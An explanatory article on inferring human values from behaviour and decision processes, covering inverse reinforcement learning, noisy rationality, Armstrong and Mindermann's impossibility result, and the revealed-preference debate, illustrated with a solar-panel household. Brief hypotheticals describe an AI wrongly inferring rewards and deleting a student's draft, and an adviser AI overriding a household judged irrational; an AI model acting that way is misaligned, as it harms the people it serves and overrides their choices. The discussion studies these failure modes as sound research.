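# Inferring human values from behaviour and from reasoning

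## Value learning and its two kinds of evidence

Value learning is the task of inferring what people value from evidence about them, so that an AI system can act on those values. Most of that evidence is behaviour, but the same behaviour can have different motives. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses solar panels as an example. A household may install them out of concern for the climate, to save money, for both reasons, or for neither (perhaps the street suffers power cuts). Financial and environmental motives often overlap. In the January 2022 survey behind Pew Research Center's *More U.S. homeowners say they are considering home solar panels*, 92% of the US homeowners who had installed panels or seriously considered them gave lower bills as a reason and 81% gave helping the environment, so at least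 73% gave both.

A household's motive for buying solar panels matters when somebody has to make another decision on its behalf. Suppose an AI system picks the household's electricity contract, and the cheapest one comes from a supplier that burns coal. A household that bought its panels to save money would probably be pleased with that contract, while one that bought them for the climate would not. Officials who design solar subsidies have a similar problem, and Liscio and colleagues argue that knowing which trade-offs influenced citizens would help with later decisions as well as the present one.

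Programmers could try to write down the household's values by hand. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety research group, announced a paper by Nate Soares, warns that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", and the program may be a poor match for its makers' intentions. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, therefore describes the problem as building AI systems that first learn human values and then act on them. The more such a system can affect, the more it has to know about those values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, remarks that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to run away from one. A system that chooses songs can ignore this preference, but one with wide powers has to get such preferences right without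 ever having seen them demonstrated.

Usage of "value learning" varies a little. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term only for working out how well a decision serves a given value. It uses "value inference" for finding which values matter to people, how each person ranks them and how to combine the rankings. The broad sense of "value learning" covers both.

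### Values, preferences and reward functions

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines values as the abstract motivations behind people's opinions and actions, such as sustainability and economic efficiency. Two people can hold both of these values but disagree about which matters more.

A preference carries less information than a value. It ranks one option above another, such as solar panels above a bare roof, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the ranking doesn't include what makes the better option better. Sometimes the ranking an observer would infer from a choice also looks plainly wrong. Sotala's example is the Less Is More test, in which children know they will get the treats from whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the fuller tray anyway,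 but few people would conclude that they want fewer treats.

A reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is for the person. Economists' utility functions are similar, but they can score a whole history at once, whereas a standard reward function scores one step at a time and adds up the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that stepwise scores struggle to represent something like the wish to keep a promise, because what counts as keeping it depends on what happened earlier.

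One way to keep values separate is to give each its own reward function and add the functions together with weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this and treats the weights as the person's value system. However, different weights can lead to the same choice. If installing solar panels scores 1 for savings and 1 for the climate, and doing nothing scores 0 on both, a household that puts 90% of its weight on savings and 10% on the climate gives the panels a total of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. A household with the opposite weights gives them the same total, so choosing the panels doesn't reveal which weights a household has. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulation of drivers choosing routes, where correlations among the values made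 the weights harder to learn.

A single total also doesn't show which things a person values only as a means to something else. De Font-Reaulx describes Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because it lowers her chance of catching flu, not because she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A system that records "vaccinated" as a rewarding state gets her psychology wrong and cannot infer that she wants to avoid flu. Solar panels are presumably also a means. A household that wants lower bills or lower emissions would have no use for panels on a permanently shaded roof.

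### From rewards to behaviour and back

In this literature, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to an agent in each situation. Buying the panels is one entry in the household's policy. Other entries cover what the household would do if electricity prices halved or the subsidy ended, and an observer never sees most of them.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, goes from a reward function to a policy. The program looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from its starting situation $s$:

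$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

At step $t$ the agent is in situation $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and $r$ is the reward function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further in the future. Discounting can affect whether a household buys solar panels, because the savings arrive over years. Pew Research Center cites figures that put the price of a typical system in 2022 between $16,870 and $23,170 after the federal tax credit. A household that discounts the future heavily might turn the panels down even if it cares a good deal about its bills.

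Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey it alongside dynamic discrete choice, a closely related method in economics, and describe what they believe is its largest published application. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. They could instead have copied the drivers' decisions directly, but a copied policy is of little help in unfamiliar situations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add that a learned reward function suits cases where the system has to outperform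 the people it learned from.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, and they proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the reward function from the planner. The person's beliefs are also unknown. De Font-Reaulx imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Similarly, a household could have bought panels because a salesman misled it about the savings.

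### Noisy rationality and likelihood

To infer values from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about the planner. The most common assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in physics. Under this assumption, people choose better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's value.

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{value})$$

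Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn this expression into a probability by dividing it by its sum over all the options. The parameter $\beta$ represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose that installing panels is worth 2 to the household and a bare roof is worth 1, with $\beta = 1$. Then

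$$P(\text{install}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39 + 2.72} \approx 0.73$$

So the household installs the panels with a probability of 73%. With $\beta = 3$, the probability rises to 95%. It depends only on $\beta$ and the difference between the options' values, so values of 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1. Since $\beta$ multiplies this difference, a careful household with a mild preference can behave exactly like an erratic one with a strong preference.

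Researchers agree less about what the noise represents than about the formula. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume a person chooses the best option using some information the observer lacks, so the choices only look random from outside. Under a standard assumption about those unseen influences, this view leads to the same formula. AI researchers more often treat the noise as error. In value learning, the interpretation affects whether a helpful system might try to correct a household that passes up worthwhile panels. The household has made a mistake if the noise is error, but it may have had a good reason that nobody recorded, such as a plan to move house, if the noise is missing information.

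The formula also needs a list of options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who has to guess the list may get it wrong. A household that chose panels over a heat pump has revealed something different from one that chose panels over nothing. The list is explicit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models in which people compare two outputs and developers fit a reward function to their judgments. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach in this setting treats $\beta$ as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

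The 73% in the example is a likelihood, meaning how probable a piece of evidence is if a given hypothesis about the person is true. In Bayesian updating, an observer multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the observer starts with three hypotheses about the household, each with a probability of one third: it cares about money, it cares about the climate, or it cares about neither. Suppose also that the panels are worth 1 more than a bare roof if the household cares about money or the climate, and 1 less if it cares about neither. With $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods of installing are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.27. After updating, money and climate each have a probability of 42%, and "neither" has 16%. The panels are evidence against "neither", but they don't help the observer choose between money and climate.

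An observer can use any other evidence in the same way if they can assign it a probability under each hypothesis. For example, a household that cares about money is more likely to remark on high bills, and the observer can combine that remark with what the household did in one calculation that infers its beliefs and values together. Multiplying the likelihoods works if the pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis. Otherwise it counts the same information twice, as when a couple repeats to a neighbour what they told the installer.

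### Evidence of how the choice came about

Process evidence is any evidence of how a person reached a choice, rather than which option they chose. Psychologists have long used both kinds of evidence. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* contrasts an outcome-based approach, in which researchers look for the decision strategy that best predicts a person's choices, with process tracing, in which they follow the person's search for information. Two people can end up buying the same panels after searching in different ways. Somebody who decides by the first feature that separates the options will compare them on one feature at a time and stop early, while somebody who weighs everything tends to go through one option after another and use nearly all the information available.

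Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, count only observations that unfold over time before the decision as process evidence. In the wider sense, process evidence also includes what people say afterwards. A stated reason is what a person says or writes about why they made a choice. If the household writes on its subsidy form that its bills had become unaffordable, an observer has some grounds for favouring the money hypothesis over the climate one.

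Think-aloud reports record what people say while they are still deciding. A recording of the couple going through the installers' quotes could show whether they mentioned emissions before they signed. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used large language models to search for a mathematical model of how each participant made risky choices, with and without think-aloud records. Models found using the records predicted unseen data significantly better than models found from behaviour alone. For 69.4% of participants, they also belonged to a different structural class, with a shift from models that explicitly compare the options towards models built on an integrated utility.

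Response times and gaze can be measured without asking the person anything. A household that accepts an offer within minutes may strongly prefer having panels, while one that takes months may be close to indifferent. (Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues class response time as an outcome, like choice, but it is still evidence of how the person chose.) Gaze is evidence of which features of an option a person considers, so long looks at the payback table and none at the carbon figures would suggest that the person cares more about money. Some studies replace eye tracking with Mouselab, which hides each piece of information until the cursor passes over it. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* describes experiments in which people spent proportionally more time on the probabilities when they chose between gambles than when they bid for them.

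Brain signals come mostly from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for the firing of neurons. In the solar-panel case, a scan might show whether brain activity linked to valuation follows the savings figures or the emissions figures as the person reads the offer. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues give a time resolution of about one to three seconds, which is coarse because neurons fire on a scale of milliseconds. They also rate methods by distortion risk, the risk that measuring a decision changes it. This risk is higher when a person lies in a noisy scanner than when a remote camera tracks their eyes.

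The last source of evidence is direct knowledge of the decision procedure. If the household had bought its panels using a spreadsheet rule to make any investment that would pay for itself within eight years, and the spreadsheet had no column for emissions, an observer could see the motive in the formula. The observer would still have to assume that the column headings mean what they appear to mean. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this difficulty for computer programs, whose variable names may mislead. It is harder for a brain, because the observer must first work out what each signal stands for.

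## Why choices alone do not determine values

Suppose a household installs solar panels when a subsidy is available and holds off when it isn't. It may have judged the prices correctly, or it may be too impatient, giving too little weight to future savings that would let the panels pay for themselves without the subsidy. A helpful adviser would recommend unsubsidised panels only if the household is too impatient. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the adviser cannot determine which is the case from behaviour alone, however much it observes. They also argued that favouring simple explanations would not solve the problem.

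### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ gives each combination of situation and action a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes in a whole reward function and returns a policy. To keep things simple, each policy picks a single action in each situation instead of assigning probabilities. A pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi$ if

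$$p(R) = \pi$$

They also give the observer the complete policy and full knowledge of how the environment responds to actions, which is far more than any real observer would have. Watching the household for longer would add nothing. The only task left is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the policy puts no restriction on the reward function. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. A household that buys panels could therefore love money, hate money or care only about the colour of its roof, because for each of these reward functions some planner produces the same purchase.

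The theorem also causes trouble for Bayesian updating. To compare reward functions, an observer needs the likelihood of the policy under each one:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last term is the prior probability of each planner, and without it the likelihood is undefined. Assuming noisy rationality supplies this prior by putting all the probability on one family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Christiano raised a related worry in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. A system that tries to help has to find a better policy than the one it learns from, so it needs a way to tell which parts of that policy are mistakes.

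To measure how much harm this ignorance could do, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the gap between the best achievable total reward and the total that a policy achieves:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R)(s) = V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the expected total reward of the best policy for $R$, starting from situation $s$. The argument uses a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function under which that policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

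Every reward function $R$ has an opposite, $-R$, and a policy that scores well on one scores badly on the other. For any policy, the regret under $R$ and the regret under $-R$ add up to the gap between the highest and lowest possible total reward under $R$, so at least one of them is half that gap or more.

Suppose an AI system has to choose between a coal contract and a wind contract. One is worth 1 to the household and the other −1, but the system doesn't know which is which. If it commits to coal, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 either way, and no other method has a better worst case. This bound applies only to the worst case. A system with good grounds for thinking that the household dislikes coal would do much better than a coin toss, but those grounds cannot come from the household's policy alone.

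### The degenerate pairs

Some of the compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that they fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing about it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three, which can be illustrated with the solar-panel household. The household has two possible actions, install or wait, and its policy is to install when the subsidy is on and wait when it is off.

The indifferent pair, $(p_\pi, 0)$, combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the planner from the proof of Theorem 1. That planner returns the household's policy, "install if on, wait if off", whatever reward function it is given. On this account the household wants nothing and acts as if by reflex.

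The greedy pair, $(p_g, R_\pi)$, uses a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever the household does and 0 to anything else. The reversed pair, $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$, reverses the sign of both, so the household's choices score −1 and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

| Situation | Household's action | $R_\pi$ for install / wait | Highest reward | $-R_\pi$ for install / wait | Lowest reward |
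|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy on | Install | 1 / 0 | Install | −1 / 0 | Install |
| Subsidy off | Wait | 0 / 1 | Wait | 0 / −1 | Wait |

Both pairs reproduce the policy in both situations. Under the greedy pair, the household wants to do exactly what it does, so it never makes a mistake, while under the reversed pair it dislikes every choice it makes and loses a point at each step.

Most people would call all three explanations absurd and look for something like "the household wants lower bills and is somewhat impatient", which allows for both wants and mistakes. But this explanation fits the policy no better than the absurd ones do.

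### Why a preference for short descriptions does not exclude them

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this strategy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions. The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, which makes them nearly as simple as a compatible pair can be.

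Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest description of the household's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and that each conversion takes at most 100. Every compatible pair must then take at least 999,900 bits, because a shorter pair could be converted into a description of the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The indifferent pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so no explanation of the household can be more than 200 bits shorter than the indifferent pair.

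The same approach also fails to separate a sensible pair from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner $-p$ by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so $(-p, -R)$ is compatible whenever $(p, R)$ is, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs. If $(p, R)$ is a household that wants lower bills and pursues them imperfectly, $(-p, -R)$ is a household that wants higher bills and fails to get them in exactly the same pattern. This is a more dangerous confusion than the indifferent pair, because a system that maximised $-R$ would aim for whatever the household most wants to avoid.

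More data on a person's behaviour wouldn't help choose between the pairs of values and decision procedures that fit their choices. These pairs all predict the same behaviour, so they have the same likelihood, and their relative odds stay as the prior set them. A standard simplicity prior sets those odds by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a simplicity prior would count against it. They call this a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative. A sensible pair has to contain detailed numbers about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to include the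 strength of this effect for each product and each person.

Inferring values from choices also requires deciding what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about what was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one. They can't prove that no simple route to sensible values exists, because "sensible" here means compatible with human judgments about rationality, and a formal definition of those judgments would probably already solve the problem.

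Much of the result still holds if the conjecture is false. A sensible pair might then be among the simplest, but the degenerate pairs would be nearly as simple. The size of the gap depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Somebody could design a language in which the true planner and reward function have the code "0" and every rival needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by calling a language reasonable only if converting one pair to another adds at most some constant $c$ to the complexity, where $c$ should be "intuitively low enough". Ordinary programming languages probably qualify. Choosing a language built to make human-like explanations short would amount to making a normative assumption.

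The constant is still a weak point in the proofs. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a pair that is 20 bits shorter than another is about a million times more probable. A simplicity prior could therefore strongly favour the sensible pair if that pair is slightly shorter than its rivals, and the proofs show only that this is not guaranteed.

Changing the measure of complexity doesn't seem to help much. A measure that includes running time would not penalise the indifferent pair, which is as fast as the policy itself. It might penalise the greedy pair, which has to consult the policy once for every available action, but that pair becomes nearly as fast if the planner can read the code of its reward function. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone would favour the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero. Another suggestion, requiring the planner and the reward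 function to be about equally complex, would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in half of the situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

One could object that this style of argument would also make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. A physicist could likewise replace the laws of nature with a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can rerun an experiment from different starting conditions and see whether the proposed law still holds. To do the same with a person, an observer would need to watch one planner work on several reward functions and know what those reward functions were.

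### Ambiguity that more environments can cure

Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities that remain even if the person is perfectly rational. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is harmless because the ranking of the options also stays the same.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two motives lead to the same choice in one environment, like the household's two possible reasons for buying panels. If the household is rational, the observer can resolve this by watching it in another environment, such as one where coal provides the cheapest electricity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Amin and Singh (2016), who showed that observing optimal behaviour across a rich enough class of environments removes this kind of ambiguity.

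However, observing behaviour in new environments solves this problem only if the observer knows that the behaviour is optimal. If the household picks the coal contract, it may care mainly about its bills, or it may care about the climate but not have read the small print. Both explanations can still fit its choices if it is offered more contracts, as long as the observer may adjust the planner. The policy in Theorem 1 already covers every situation in the model, so there are no new environments left to try.

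### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. If an AI system wrongly attributed the missed deadline to a bias towards short-term rewards, it might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. It might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

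Since Theorem 1 rules out learning a planner without assumptions, the paper adds some. The first is that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The paper calls this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also not enough, because an observer could still interpret an optimal person with reward function $r^*$ as someone who minimises $-r^*$ in every environment.

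They therefore tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, they gave the system the person's reward function for some tasks, and it learned the planner from those tasks and applied it to the rest. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal. The system first trained its model of the planner, a neural network, on simulated optimal agents, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

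In the experiments, simulated agents stood in for people and moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations or took detours to avoid them, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Shah and colleagues also included an optimal agent and noisy versions of every agent. They scored each method by the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect using the reward function the method inferred.

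| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the planner beat both of the usual assumptions on average, but the last row is the most relevant to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, yet the model predicted behaviour better. On new grids with the walls moved, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near optimal. So a model can predict what somebody will do without being a useful guide to what they want, and choosing between these two models by their predictions would have selected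 the one that inferred the rewards less accurately.

The neural network was also an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact one, the score for the optimal agent rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that the precision lost by planning with a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. Their full results look more mixed if the method must also work for people who choose noisily. The exact planner did very well on most of the agents without noise, even though it was wrong about their biases, but it scored only 8.7% on the agent that was noisy but otherwise rational. Its average over all the agents was 71.9%, well below both of the successful learning methods.

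It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to people. The experiments were small simulations, and the researchers knew the true rewards because they had written them. With real people, the "known" rewards would depend on someone's judgment of what a person wanted in a given task. The assumption that people are close to optimal is also a judgment, and most of the simulated agents happened to be close to optimal.

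### How people manage to read each other

People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, as most would about the three-year-olds and the treats in Sotala's example. This looks like evidence against Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since Theorem 1 applies to people too.

They reply that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a person's values or errors and cannot be learned from observation alone. People might assume, for example, that children like treats and that people seldom fail at everything they attempt. Two observers who share such assumptions will reach similar conclusions from the same behaviour, but they might not if they shared only a preference for simple explanations.

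This reply is slightly at odds with the evidence for their conjecture, where they stress how much judgments of rationality vary and cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The two claims are compatible if people agree about easy cases and disagree about hard ones, which seems plausible. But then the shared assumptions would settle the case of the children and the treats but not that of the impatient household.

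Even a small normative assumption can rule out many reward functions. If an observer can assume that the household prefers a lower bill to a higher one, other things equal, that rules out the zero reward function and the opposite of any reward function that ranks the two bills correctly. Many others would remain, including ones that exaggerate how much the household cares about its bills. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data, but they leave finding those assumptions to later work.

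### Revealed preference and the mentalist reply

Some economists would deny that there are any values to find behind people's choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued this in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011), an essay they wrote in 2005 against using brain science and psychology to test economic models. They belong to the revealed-preference tradition, which treats a preference as a description of what somebody chooses. On their view, two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. The household that loves low bills and the one that hates them but chooses badly would therefore count as the same hypothesis, and Theorem 1 would show only that the split between planner and reward function has no content.

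The main argument of "The Case for Mindless Economics", as quoted in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), is that if a theory inspired by psychology makes new predictions about choices, economists can test it against choices, and the psychology behind it no longer matters. If it makes no new predictions, it adds nothing. The paper accepts that economists can take ideas from psychology, but not that they can reject a model because of a brain scan. Econlib (2006) finds a sensible observation behind this, that results in one field cannot contradict another field that studies something else, just as a study of cats can't refute a theorem about prime numbers.

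They also call welfare analysis based on neuroeconomics "a form of social activism", because it involves recommending that people change their preferences or that somebody in authority intervene on their behalf. This is a reasonable worry about the household's adviser, which might rely on a theory that the household is impatient to press it to buy panels it has repeatedly turned down. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that modelling people as irrational can give an AI system a reason to override them.

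The testing argument is less convincing, because choices often cannot settle questions that economists want to answer. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. In the standard formula, an asset's price depends on how investors value money in different circumstances and on what they expect the asset to pay. If prices swing, price data alone cannot show whether investors' attitudes to risk or their expectations changed. Asking investors what they expect could help, and if their answers also predicted later prices, even somebody who cared only about prices would want the survey. Schipper (2010) argues in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, since it has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

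Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, offer the fullest reply. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of a person and not just summaries of behaviour. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists use the pots they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived. An economist could similarly use only choices as evidence and still hold that they are evidence of something else, as the phrase "revealed preference" suggests.

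Their positive argument compares economics with other sciences. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories need them, although nobody observes an electron directly. The best theories of economic decisions contain things that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, economists should provisionally treat these as real too, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.

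Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one out of politeness. When the large apple is gone, the guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because the guest chooses medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or ranking combinations of apple and occasion. Each of these could produce the same choices, but they involve different thoughts and might lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Dietrich and List would look for more evidence, including what the guest says about the choice.

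If no evidence settles the matter, they would fall back on Occam's razor and choose a theory that posits neither too many entities nor too few. That advice is hard to apply to Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs. The indifferent pair posits almost nothing, because its household has no wants, and it is about as short as a compatible description can be. An observer can reject it as too sparse only by assuming already that the household wants something.

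*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* criticises mentalism, arguing that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural answers. Dietrich and List identify mental states partly by the role they play, but the paper objects that hypotheses about such roles amount to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. If this is right, the dispute over whether preferences are "real" matters less than it seems. The outputs can still include more than choices, such as the explanations people would give. Two guests who both take the small apple differ if one would explain it by mentioning good manners and the other by mentioning the host's approval.

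For value learning, the more important difference may be its purpose. An economist predicting how many households will buy panels at a given price can perhaps ignore why they buy them. An AI system that tries to do better for a household than the household does for itself has to treat some of the household's choices as mistakes, and it can't identify the mistakes from a description of those choices alone.

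A mentalist who collects more evidence still needs normative assumptions. Speech and writing are behaviour too, so the household's policy can include what it writes on its subsidy form, and the indifferent planner will reproduce the form along with the purchase. The reason on the form supports the money hypothesis only if the observer assumes that people's stated reasons tend to match their motives. Evidence about how a decision is made, such as the poker player's algorithm in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, can distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce identical behaviour. But the observer still has to judge whether a brain signal favouring the panels reflects something the person values or a passing impulse.

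## Preferences read from the decision process and the brain

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand that Alice could have played the same way for two opposite reasons. She holds the king of clubs and the king of hearts. The five cards she shares with Bob include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he might have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the pot, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and the hand ends.

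Alice may want the money, or she may be pursuing Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out an algorithm for each motive. Both take Alice's cards, the shared cards and Bob's behaviour as input. The money algorithm estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards alone. It calls if the estimate is above 0.5, and here it is 989/990, or about 0.999. The love algorithm estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour alone and calls if the estimate is below 0.5. Since Bob looks confident, the estimate might be 0.2, and Alice calls because she expects to lose.

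Somebody who saw only the call couldn't tell which algorithm she was using. Somebody who read the code could see which evidence she relied on, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. In this example more hands would also help, because the two algorithms agree in only some of them:

| Alice's cards | Bob's betting | Money algorithm | Love algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
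| Strong | Confident | Call | Call |
| Strong | Timid | Call | Fold |
| Weak | Confident | Fold | Call |
| Weak | Timid | Fold | Fold |

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that if Alice is human, observers could learn her motive from other situations, such as one where she knew Bob's cards, but only by making normative assumptions.

### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers the agent's inputs and outputs, and so its policy. White-box knowledge covers the mechanism that turns the inputs into outputs. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels showing which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, which are preferences and which select the action.

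For Alice, black-box knowledge would be the complete table. White-box knowledge would be her program with every variable and function name replaced by a random string, so a reader could follow each step without being told what it represented. Structured white-box knowledge would be the program with the correct names.

Someone with full access to one level can learn everything about that level. For example, anyone who could run Alice's program on any hand could fill in the whole table. Inferring the next level is harder, because many different mechanisms produce the same table (a programmer can always add steps that don't affect the output). Engineers who reconstruct a mechanism from its inputs and outputs usually pick one that suits their purpose. Armstrong thinks that preferring simple mechanisms also works well at this stage.

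He doesn't think it works for the labels. An observer could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram of the mechanism. An observer could also call almost all of the program the action selector and reduce the beliefs and preferences to wires that pass information along. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify the boundaries between the parts. It is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, which produces the person's behaviour whatever the person wants.

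When people deal with one another, they seem to combine what they observe of others' behaviour with a theory of mind, their ideas about what goes on inside other people's minds. For example, if a speaker freezes on stage, most of the audience will conclude that the speaker is afraid.

### Attaching the labels to the world

Suppose an observer has the code of the money algorithm with the names erased. The program computes a number from the cards and calls if the number is above 0.5. With Alice's kings, the number is 0.999. This could be how strongly she believes she will win, in which case she wants to win. It could also be how strongly she believes she will lose, in which case she is badly mistaken and wants to lose. Both interpretations fit every line of the code and every hand she could play, so white-box knowledge alone doesn't rule out the reversed reward function.

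To choose between the readings, the observer has to work out what the number refers to. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the old problem of symbol grounding, and it arises for signals in a brain as well as for variables in a program.

Armstrong suggests an empirical remedy, which is to treat an internal variable as referring to a feature of the world to the extent that knowing the variable lets someone predict the feature. The observer could record Alice's number over thousands of hands and check who had the better cards. If Alice had them in about nine out of ten hands where the number was 0.9, the number would be a good candidate for her estimated chance of winning. The interpretation that she expects to lose would then require her to be wrong nearly all the time.

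One difficulty is that a variable can predict several things at once. Alice's number would also predict whether she holds high cards and whether she will be richer in an hour. The observer can separate some of these by changing the circumstances, for instance by dealing her a winning hand of low cards.

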